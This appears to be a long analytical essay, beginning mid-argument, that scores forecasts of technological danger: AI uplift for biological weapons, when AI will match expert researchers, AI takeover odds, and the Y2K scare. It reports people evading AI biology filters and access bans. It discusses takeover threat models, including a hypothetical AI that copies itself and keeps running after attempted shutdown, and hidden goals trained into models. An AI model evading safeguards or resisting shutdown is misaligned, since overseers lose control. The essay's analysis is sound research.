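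Better models might help with the other tasks too, so the figure for 2026 could be higher than 11%. Mak also co-wrote SecureBio's October article calling the tacit-knowledge barrier a myth, so the reanalysis supports a view she already held. The notebooks are still good evidence, because they record what people did.

Growing cells depends heavily on tacit knowledge, such as clean technique and a trained eye, and the researchers had expected beginners to find it hard. But more than half of the beginners in the trial who worked without AI managed it.

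### Newer models and trained biologists

AI has a much larger effect when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. About 90% said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. That matters for Amodei's condition, because guardrails that most beginners can get past offer limited protection.

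For its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran two trials in which biologists with doctorates, but no weapons expertise, wrote detailed plans with the model's help. According to *Section 2*, part of an outside summary of that report, the plans for a virology project averaged 4.3 critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to defeat the plan. Plans written with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6, and those written with the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Nobody produced a complete plan that would work.

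In the other trial, the biologists planned a catastrophic attack. *CB Threat Models*, from the same summary, reports that no plan was both realistic enough to carry out and much better because of the model. The model tended to favor complicated approaches over practical ones and was poor at telling which ideas were feasible, even though it scored 57% on the virology test, compared with 22% for experts.

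In its own assessments, Anthropic has become more worried with each generation of models. In the *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, it said it could not rule out that the model gave meaningful help with biological weapons, and it released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution. In mid-2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It did not think the model had reached the company's higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

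This is the closest thing to support for Amodei's forecast from the forecast period, and it comes from his own company. However, it concerns actors with plenty of resources, who may already have a laboratory and trained staff, while Amodei warned that AI would enable a wider range of people to carry out an attack.

### Five ambiguous cases

Evidence from real use of AI is rarer than evidence from tests with volunteers. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used its models for biology work that could support weapons development. It said no private company had publicly shared such evidence before.

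- In one case, software that served dozens of researchers passed along a request for help with a grant application. The project would have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Anthropic's filters blocked the request, and the software's developer later sent such requests to more permissive models.
- A researcher planned bird flu experiments over several weeks. The filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly gave clerical help.
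- A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application on viruses related to smallpox, in about an hour. The project aimed to weaken a virus, and the filters let it through.
- Two researchers redesigned venoms or toxins, largely for medical purposes. The filters mostly let this work through as well, because Anthropic had designed them to stop beginners from recreating known weapons.

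All five involved working scientists who had got around Anthropic's ban on use in their countries. Anthropic did not claim that any of them meant harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. The same experiments could help make a vaccine or a weapon, and Anthropic often could not tell which the researchers intended. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

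Anthropic wrote that the cases were not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". The cases do show that skilled people want AI's help with risky research and will go to some trouble to get it. They don't support the idea that AI has turned amateurs into attackers, since nobody in them was an amateur. But a careful attacker would try to look like a scientist with a grant, so looking like one doesn't rule out bad intent.

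### Has the warning come true?

Amodei's warning was about access. He said AI could give more people "the technical capability" to carry out an attack. The other stages are still useful evidence.

| Stage | Record by early December 2026 | What it means for the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | AI beats virologists on written tests, but has not been shown to guide a beginner through the whole process | Partly right |
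| Access | No group is publicly known to have gained the ability to carry out a large attack from AI | Unproven |
| Use | Scientists have used AI for ambiguous research, and no large AI-assisted attack is publicly known | No support so far |
| Harm | No known mass-casualty attack | Outside what he forecast |

The answer also depends on whether we judge the warning at two years or at three. At two years, it looks wrong. The Active Site trial took place that summer, using the leading models without their biology filters, and AI did not fill in all the missing pieces for beginners. It left many of them with the wrong materials.

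It is unknown whether the warning had come true after three years. The models of July 2026 were much better than those in the trial, but that November Rodriguez and colleagues still described a laboratory trial with more advanced models as future work. Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5 suggests that the risk had grown, but the biologists' trials a few months earlier had not produced a single complete plan. I would need much stronger evidence than a written test to say that "all the missing pieces" were in place.

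Amodei can also point out that he was describing a world without guardrails, and that companies then added them, partly because people like him raised the alarm. This defence is limited because the 2025 trial found little benefit even with the filters removed, though it may become stronger as models improve. In *Anthropic report* (2026), the American doctor Céline Gounder points out that no law requires the company's safeguards, so nobody can assume that every developer will have them.

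### Too slow on tests, too fast in the laboratory

Experts expected AI to match top virologists after 2030, but it did so by April 2025. They also expected 27% of beginners with AI to finish the laboratory tasks, but only 5.2% did. They underestimated AI's progress and overestimated how well beginners would do with it, even though the same model, o3, was involved in both cases.

AI can master a written test more easily than it can help a beginner in a laboratory. Experts write the test questions in precise language, include the relevant facts and accept a written answer. The beginner has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, recognise when the advice is bad and do the work by hand. This difference is easy to miss when a test has "virology" in its name. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), by a data scientist who has worked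 in biodefence for about 15 years, examines how far such tests are from an estimate of real risk.

Laboratory work also involves many steps, and failing at one can ruin the whole project. In a hypothetical project with six steps, a beginner with a 60% chance of getting each one right has about a 5% chance of finishing (0.6⁶). If AI makes success certain on two of the steps, the chance rises only to 13% (0.6⁴). A model can therefore perform at expert level on part of the work while most beginners who use it still fail.

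A low success rate is less reassuring than it looks because the chances of success at each step multiply. If better advice raised the chance at every step from 60% to 90%, the chance of finishing would rise from 5% to 53%. The overall success rate could therefore barely change for years and then rise very quickly.

After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that 7% of beginners with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had expected too much of AI in the laboratory and may now expect too little. The people who predicted that AI would not match the virologists on the written test until after 2030 also underestimated it. Repeating the trial with current models would show whether the new forecasts are too low. The first trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026).

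## Forecasts of when AI will match expert researchers

People have so far done most of the research behind the AI systems that now hack networks and advise biologists. If AI could do that research as well as the best human experts, a company could run thousands of copies and improve all its systems much faster. Each new system might also speed up work on the next. Some forecasters think this would lead to machines that nobody can control, so they treat automated AI research as a dangerous capability in its own right.

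### Predictions from 1965

The British statistician I. J. Good described this feedback in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century. Nobody did, so his forecast has a Brier score above 0.25.

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". By 1985 they could not do most office jobs. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, 39 years after the forecast.

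Simon was an AI researcher who had already written, with Newell, a program that proved theorems in logic. They seem to have assumed that programs would soon be able to do other kinds of thinking.

These forecasts are famous partly because they failed, so surveys give a fairer record.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) repeated the survey almost unchanged, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) extended it to six conferences and journals in 2023. The main question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was when machines could do every occupation better and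 more cheaply. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

Each respondent gave three combinations of year and probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates below are when the averaged curve reaches 50% or 10%.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Even chance, every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
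| 10% chance, every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Even chance, every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines outdoing people at every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the next 14 months, during which ChatGPT came out. Only one of these forecasts has come due, which gave a 10% chance of machines reaching that point by 2025. This did not happen, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01, which is good but not impressive, since almost any sceptic would have done as well.

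The wording of the questions changed the answers far more than most news did. Questions about tasks and occupations should get similar answers, because an occupation is made up of tasks, yet the forecast dates were 77 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. In 2023, people asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50% gave a date 17 years away, while the answers of people asked for the chance by particular years implied a date 34 years away.

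The 2016 survey also asked when AI could do the job of an AI researcher. The answers averaged 80 years (2096) among people who took their first degree in Europe, 109 years for Asia and 124 for North America. The Asian group's answers were inconsistent, because they expected machines to be able to do every job, including AI research, in 104 years, but AI research itself only in 109.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such inconsistencies are a reason to doubt the forecasts. Their respondents were experts in building AI, but most had probably never had to predict when it would reach a given level of ability.

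### Scoring the milestones

The surveys also asked about narrower achievements, many of which AI has now reached. Most of the dates in the second column come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the blogger Scott Alexander. The date for the Putnam, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates, is when a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper. The best human score on that paper was 90.

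Grace and colleagues published dates that combined the answers from both ways of asking the question, while Alexander used only the answers of people who had to name a year. The numbers in brackets show how many years too late each forecast was.

| Milestone | Reached | 2016, published | 2016, Alexander | 2022, Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2020 (1) | 2019 (0) | 2027 (8) |
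| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2021 | 2024 (3) | 2026 (5) | 2025 (4) |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2022 | 2026 (4) | 2026 (4) | 2027 (5) |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 (4) | 2026 (4) | 2031 (9) |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2026 (3) | 2023 (0) | 2025 (2) |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam | 2025 | 2050 (25) | 2051 (26) | 2027 (2) |

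Whether the 2016 panel's accuracy looks remarkable or ordinary depends on how the survey asked the question. Alexander called it "mind-boggling", and his best example was the panel's forecast of when AI could write a history essay, which seemed exactly right. But the published forecast was 2026, which was three years too late.

A table of milestones that AI has reached also makes forecasters look too pessimistic, because it leaves out those that AI was expected to reach by then but didn't. The 2016 panel expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by about 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people can soon afterwards. Neither had happened by 2023. Alexander counted six milestones that the panel had expected too early and six too late.

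Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored all 32 of the 2016 milestones in February 2023. The panel had expected about nine to happen by then, and ten had. Its Brier score was 0.21, and it would have done worse if it had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to arrive 1.5 times as fast (0.29). But its forecasts were much less useful for predicting which milestones AI would reach than how many. Someone who knew only the final total and gave every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21.

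The 2022 panel did worse. It expected AI to win at poker in 2027, although AI had beaten a World Series champion in 2019. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and, on Alexander's count, met five milestones that the panel had put four to ten years away. In all, he found nine milestones that the panel had dated too late. He found none that it had dated too early, but he was writing in 2023 and the panel's earliest date was 2024, so none could have been. More seriously, the panel had given eight of the nine late milestones less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

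Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current date. If "hard but not impossible" always means six years away, the predicted date moves a year later every year until AI suddenly reaches the milestone. The typical milestone date slipped by three years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which partly supports him.

The largest errors were in forecasts of research-level work, which matters most here. In 2023 the panel thought AI would take until 2050 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics without human help. In November 2026 AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a commonly cited example of such a problem. Even if that proof needed some human help, 2050 now looks more than 20 years too late.

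The same panel predicted that it would be 2042 before AI could take a one-sentence question, carry out the study and write a good machine-learning paper about it. In 2025, a paper written by an AI system from the Japanese company Sakana AI passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. Workshops are easier to get into than the conference itself, but models have become much better since then.

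### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over all programming in early 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, a leading forecaster, and Scott Alexander.

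Kokotajlo had a good record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes his 2021 post *What 2026 Looks Like* as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed. However, this praise comes from a colleague, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog.

The AI Futures Project tried to make the predictions in *AI 2027* specific enough to check, and graded those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

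| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The best score on the programming test was already 72% when the scenario came out, so it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. The group estimated that progress on its numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the takeover of programming would begin in late 2027, 31 months after publication instead of 20, and superintelligence, the final stage, would arrive in mid-2029.

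The forecasters had an obvious conflict of interest in grading their own predictions, but they chose a harsh method. Averaging all 15 predictions equally would have given 75%. They averaged by category instead, which gave a lower score, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Progress in the length of programming task that AI can complete, an important measure, was at 66% of the pace in their published graph and 104% of the pace in a corrected version. The AI Futures Project (2026) later argued that its forecast of how much AI would speed up research had perhaps been graded too low, because the project had overestimated the starting point.

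Few forecasts have been graded independently. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a separate survey, but the AI Futures Project helped write it. The surveyed forecasters made similar mistakes. They expected a score of 88% on the programming test by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. They also expected AI companies to earn about half the revenue they actually did.

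*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades another forecast of human-level AI by 2027, made in an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade away.

The scenario's record for 2026 is mixed so far. It described a late-2025 AI system as a good hacker, and Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in April 2026, a few months later than the scenario's date. In the scenario, the stock market rises 30% in 2026, but by early December the technology-heavy Nasdaq index was up only a few per cent.

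### Later, then earlier

The forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Most of the revisions concern when an AI company will have an "Automated Coder", meaning that it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario has AI take over programming in early 2027 |
| End of 2025 | Kokotajlo gives even odds of an Automated Coder by late 2029 |
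| April 2026 | He moves this to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | The group moves its dates slightly earlier again |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 |

The date in the first row comes from a story and is not one by which anyone gave even odds. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the authors say they were never confident that human-level AI would arrive in 2027. The April revision comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the August one from its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

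The November forecast in the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* is bolder than it looks, because replacing the best researchers is harder than replacing programmers. Before that forecast, even the author who expected AI to replace the best researchers soonest had given only even odds of it happening before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts could fail if companies or governments deliberately slowed development, which the update explicitly allows for.

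Revising in both directions is a good sign, because a forecaster whose next move is predictable should have made it already. But the even-odds date shifted by well over a year in the first four months of 2026, so any one version is only a rough estimate.

The main evidence for the November update is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company. This is the right thing to measure, but hard to measure well. In 2025 METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced programmers to use AI on their own projects. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now badly out of date, but the experiment gives good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

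Faster programming also doesn't speed up all research equally. Anthropic's technical staff told the company in a survey that AI roughly doubled their coding speed. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and running experiments takes the rest. Doubling the speed of coding cuts the total time by a quarter, so research goes only 1.33 times as fast:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/2) ≈ 1.33

Even infinitely fast coding would only double the speed of research, so an intelligence explosion also requires AI to choose better experiments or need fewer of them.

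### How the sceptics did

Sceptics have made bad forecasts too. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the end of that year, ChatGPT could explain this. Both specialists and generalists in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad years later than it did.

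The roboticist Rodney Brooks did better by giving dates. In *My Dated Predictions* (2018), he said that no program before 2023 would be able to keep track of a long conversation without falling into obvious patterns. ChatGPT, which arguably can, appeared a month before 2023 began. He also predicted that robot hands with human-like dexterity would not be generally available before 2030, and that forecast is still open.

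*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, appeared the same month as *AI 2027*. It argued that AI would transform the economy over decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are clear, but neither has a deadline, so evidence could refute them but never fully confirm them.

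In late 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus bet against AI being able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Miles Brundage, who had led the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, took the other side. The tasks include making a Nobel-quality scientific discovery and writing a Pulitzer-quality book. The loser will give money to charity, $2,000 if it is Marcus and $20,000 if it is Brundage. At those odds, Brundage needed to be more than 91% confident for the bet to make financial sense.

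Sceptics have been most wrong about what AI could never learn from text and how soon it would master difficult mathematics. They have been more accurate about physical work and about when machines will replace people altogether. Nobody has yet shown an AI system that can run a leading laboratory's research without human researchers, so those who predicted in 2025 that no system would do this by the end of 2026 will probably be right.

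### Claims that are still open

The deadline for the AI Futures Project's November forecasts is the end of 2027. The best evidence that the first had come true would be a leading company's research continuing at full speed after its human researchers stopped contributing. If progress slowed sharply without them, the forecast would have failed. Companies could test this for a few weeks on part of their research, but they would have to publish the result for anyone else to score the forecast.

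Judging the second forecast, that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, requires blind comparisons in fields the developers did not choose. Otherwise the assessment could repeat the problem with the virology test, on which AI matched experts long before it was much help in the laboratory. If the forecast comes true, the author who said 65% will score 0.12 and the one who said 35% will score 0.42. If it doesn't, the scores will be reversed.

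Paul Christiano made a more alarming claim that month. He helped invent the standard method of training AI with human feedback, once led safety work at a US government institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him opening a lecture series in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

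"High risk" is vague, but other reports from the same month include numbers. The numbers are easy to confuse because they cover different events and conditions.

| Event | Period | Condition | Chance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | One year | Nobody slows development | 1 in 3 | Patel |
| AI takeover | One year | None reported | About 10% | Constantin |
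| AI takeover | Three years | AI companies take no proactive steps | Near 50% | EconoTimes |

(The sources are Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, and EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).)

Christiano is far more worried than most AI researchers were in 2023. The median respondent to that year's survey gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of power, within 100 years. Much has changed since then, and the survey's poor record of predicting AI milestones is a reason not to rely on that 5%, but it isn't evidence that the risk is 50%.

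The three-year figure is conditional, like the Graham-Talent commission's forecast with its "unless". If 2029 ends without a takeover, defenders of the figure could say that proactive steps prevented one, so Christiano would need to say now which steps would count.

Nobody may be able to score a takeover forecast if it comes true, and we also learn only a little if it doesn't. Suppose companies take no such steps and three years pass without a takeover. Christiano would have given that outcome a 50% chance, and a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% would have given it 99%, so it favours the sceptic by only about two to one.

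His forecast about capability is a better test, because people can check it before any takeover. It would be strong evidence for the forecast if, by November 2027, a system could plan and carry out long projects better than any human organisation, including in fields its developers had not trained it for, or if AI research had become several times faster over the year. If development continued without a slowdown and neither had happened, a one-in-three forecast would score 0.11 and still be defensible, but he should lower his three-year estimate unless he could explain the delay.

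Evidence about control also matters, because a very capable system that reliably obeyed people would not take over. An AI system that copied itself to outside computers and kept working after its developers tried to shut it down would support his fears. If developers could repeatedly find and remove hidden goals that an independent team had trained into their most capable models, that would count against his estimate.

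## Where the forecasts went right and wrong across the cases

The table lists one main claim from each of the eight cases, with the public record as of early December 2026. "Too early" means the deadline passed before the event happened, and "too late" means the event came sooner than forecast.

| Claim | Deadline | Stage claimed | Demonstration | Access | Use | Harm | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
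| Terrorists use a weapon of mass destruction, probably biological | 2013 | Use | Yes, by states | No group known | Small attacks | No mass casualties | Too early (Rees's 2020 version unresolved) |
| Amateurs make dangerous viruses | 2016 in one scenario, mostly undated | Access | By specialists only | None known | None known | None known | Too early |
| Gain-of-function research causes a pandemic | None (a yearly risk) | Harm | Yes | Yes, specialist laboratories | Yes, as research | Unknown | Unresolved |
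| A cyberattack does "widespread harm" to a nation | 2025 | Harm | On a small scale | Probably some states | Yes, with limited damage | Below the threshold | Too early |
| A quantum computer breaks RSA-2048 | One in seven by 2026, even odds by 2031 | Demonstration | No | No | No | No | Unresolved for 2031 |
| Fully automated, advanced cyberattacks are unlikely | "To 2027" | Access | Yes, on a test network | No hostile group known | None known | None known | Too late on demonstration, otherwise unresolved |
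| AI lets many more people carry out biological attacks | July 2025 to July 2026 | Access | Partly | None known | None known | None known | Too early at two years, unresolved at three |
| AI replaces the best human AI researchers | End of 2027 | Demonstration | Not yet | No | No | No | Unresolved (older forecasts of narrower research skills were too late) |

### Early about harm, late about tests

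Warnings about attackers and damage were mostly too early, while recent forecasts of AI test performance were mostly too late. Forecasts of test performance from outside the eight cases were also too late. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time it did, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Across that contest and three other AI tests, specialists gave the actual results an average probability of 25%, and superforecasters 10%.

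In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median expert said 3.4 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Some forecasts fit the pattern badly. Herbert Simon's prediction about computer chess was 29 years too early, even though it concerned a measurable contest. The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed did quite well on five AI tests in 2025. They were almost exactly right on two (open-ended machine-learning problems and very hard mathematics), too low on hacking and computer use, and too high on fixing software bugs. Most of them followed AI closely, so other forecasts may have been too late partly because the forecasters paid less attention to the field. *Artificial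 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which machine-learning researchers badly underestimated test scores at first but had improved by the second year.

There are also exceptions where events came sooner than forecast. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and chemical risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and it did. The rating is a company's judgement rather than an attack, but this warning of danger came sooner than most respondents expected. AI companies' revenue also grew much faster than they expected, so ordinary customers, at least, can start using a technology faster than forecasters expect.

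Eight cases are too few to prove much. Five of them have errors that clearly fit the pattern, if we count the older forecasts in the last row. If forecasts were as likely to be early as late, five independent ones would all fit a pattern chosen in advance about one time in 32. But nobody chose this pattern in advance, the cases share some of the same experts and fears, and all eight are well-known warnings rather than a random sample. A list of warnings also leaves out events that nobody warned about.

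A more basic problem is that a forecast can date a catastrophe too late only if the catastrophe happens. Few of the predicted catastrophes happened, so nearly every wrong date in a warning of harm had to be too early.

The forecasts that were too early were also mostly older and about physical damage, while those that were too late were recent and about software. The 2022 tournament helps separate these differences because the same people answered questions about both kinds of technology in the same year. They were too early on clean energy. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 32 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as the machines did. Neither forecast involved an attacker or a government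 warning, which suggests that whether a forecast is about software or physical work matters at least as much as whether it is about tests or harm.

### The steps between a demonstration and an attack

One explanation for the early warnings is that a demonstration leaves out most of the work. Experiments on AI and biology, which test similar knowledge at a desk and in a laboratory, support this. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of how much AI helps people. Laboratory studies with 8, 10 and 153 participants found no clear benefit, although the two smallest could hardly have detected one. But on computer-based problems, the 57 beginners whom Zhang and colleagues tested were about four times as accurate with AI (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9).

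*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, also treats skill rather than knowledge as the usual barrier for an untrained person.

Organisation matters as well as manual skill. Jefferson and colleagues describe a student in the iGEM competition who joined to do computer modelling and hoped to learn some laboratory work too. The student gave up after a few weeks because learning the basics would have taken longer than the project allowed. The team then split the work by what each member already knew. Scientists at a workshop held by Jefferson and colleagues compared this to aircraft, which engineers build from standard parts but members of the public still can't build and fly.

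Part of this gap may close. In the trial with 153 beginners, Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture of their work for it to examine. METR points out that such a trial measures people's ability to use a model as well as the model itself, and that others may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

If this explanation is right, the gap should also be much shorter for hacking, where most of the steps are software. AI models went from barely completing beginners' tasks in early 2024 to taking over a hardened test network in late 2026. But destroying a turbine or cutting off a region's power for weeks still involves physical equipment and repair crews.

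### Skill and intent in the same person

An attack requires motive as well as capability. *Anthrax revisited* lists a motive, material resources, information and practical knowledge among the requirements for deliberate misuse of biology. One of the five "myths" that Jefferson and colleagues identify is that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks. By "myths" they mean misleading assumptions rather than plain falsehoods.

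Suppose a million people could make a dangerous virus, and one person in ten million wants to kill strangers on a huge scale. If skill and intent are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. The real number could be lower, because people train for years among colleagues who may notice something wrong. That didn't stop the army scientist blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, though. If AI raised the number of skilled people to ten million, the expected number with both would rise to one, and decades without an attack would have given little warning of that change.

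This explanation is hard to test because nobody can count people who keep such intentions secret. It fits the cyber record fairly well. Ransomware gangs are skilled and willing to commit crimes, but they want money, and they have caused far more extortion than destruction. The explanation can't account for why forecasters were too early on hydrogen.

### Who gains from a warning, and who from dismissing it

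People who warn of dangerous capabilities often have something to gain. Jefferson and colleagues note that the "myths" about synthetic biology help win support and resources. Some of the field's founders promised that synthetic biology would make biology easier for anyone to engineer, and warned that anyone might misuse it. Exaggerating how easy the work would become made both the promise and the danger look bigger.

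*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* found that policy papers on the subject rarely mentioned tacit knowledge. One paper that did mention it called it an important barrier to biological weapons, but presented synthetic biology as about to remove that barrier. At the time, at least two of its authors worked at the research centre that was trying to remove it.

Incentives inside an organisation can favour alarm even when nobody is selling anything. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) describes the incentives officials and managers faced before the year 2000, when many people expected computers to fail. Managers who opposed expensive repairs would get little credit if they were right and could be heavily blamed or sued if they were wrong. Backing the repairs was safe either way, because if nothing failed, the repairs would seem to have worked.

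Sceptics have interests too. A company facing new rules gains if officials dismiss a danger, and a public critic has a reputation to protect. Quiggin argued in newspapers in 1999 that the fears were exaggerated, so his later analysis defended his own forecast.

Guessing at incentives can also mislead. Some people in Epoch AI's survey thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. That may be one reason the median forecast for the best score was 62%, when the actual figure was 82%. Incentives are probably better at explaining which claims spread than which are wrong. The tournament forecasters had no obvious stake in carbon removal but were still far too optimistic about it.

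### Did the warning prevent the event?

The year-2000 (Y2K) problem is a good test of the claim that a warning looks false only because people acted on it. Many old programs stored the year as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Forecasts ranged from economic damage to the collapse of society. Worldwide spending on preparations was an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Canberra Times reported that supporters of the spending took this as proof that it had worked, while sceptics took it as proof of waste.

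Comparing countries helps because some did much less than others to prepare for Y2K. The table draws on Quiggin and on *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem.

| Place | Preparation | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $100 billion | Late Medicare payments, a degraded spy satellite and other mostly brief faults |
| Australia | About A$12 billion, by the official estimate | In the first hour, nothing worse than a ticket machine printing the wrong date |
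| Italy | Critical systems only, with an official body that first met in February 1999 | No serious failures |
| Eastern Europe | Very little | No major problems |

If only the repairs had prevented disaster, Italy should have had far more trouble than Australia. A British task force had advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year.

One reply from defenders of the spending was that some countries had escaped because they depended less on computers. Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that the head of New Zealand's Y2K commission thought this was true of countries such as Russia and Vietnam, and The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* made the same point about developing countries. As Quiggin says, this explanation is reasonable for Vietnam but not for Italy. Countries with older computers should also have had more of the faulty programs.

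The Senate committee argued more convincingly that late starters had copied tools and lessons from the countries that went first. Some also set their clocks back or kept extra staff ready to work by hand. The comparison therefore understates what the early repairs achieved. Countries also hid faults, though none could have hidden a national power failure. Deseret News quotes Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, saying that many people abroad were too embarrassed to report faults.

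The strongest evidence that the danger was exaggerated came from tests before the deadline. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of the chips built into machinery would fail. By the end of 1999, testing suggested a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Repairs can't explain the difference, because the tests showed that nearly all the chips would have worked without them.

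The disaster forecast was therefore mostly a false alarm, although the bug was real and repairs prevented some faults. It is less clear how much money was wasted. Quiggin thinks most of it was, and that organisations should have fixed only their most critical systems in advance and the rest only if they failed. The research company IDC put the cost of the exaggeration at $70 billion, about a fifth of its estimate of world spending. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, complained that many organisations had spent a fortune and refused to share what they found. Neither the American nor the Australian government carried out a proper evaluation afterwards. The Senate committee called the spending justified, but it had helped to lead the effort.

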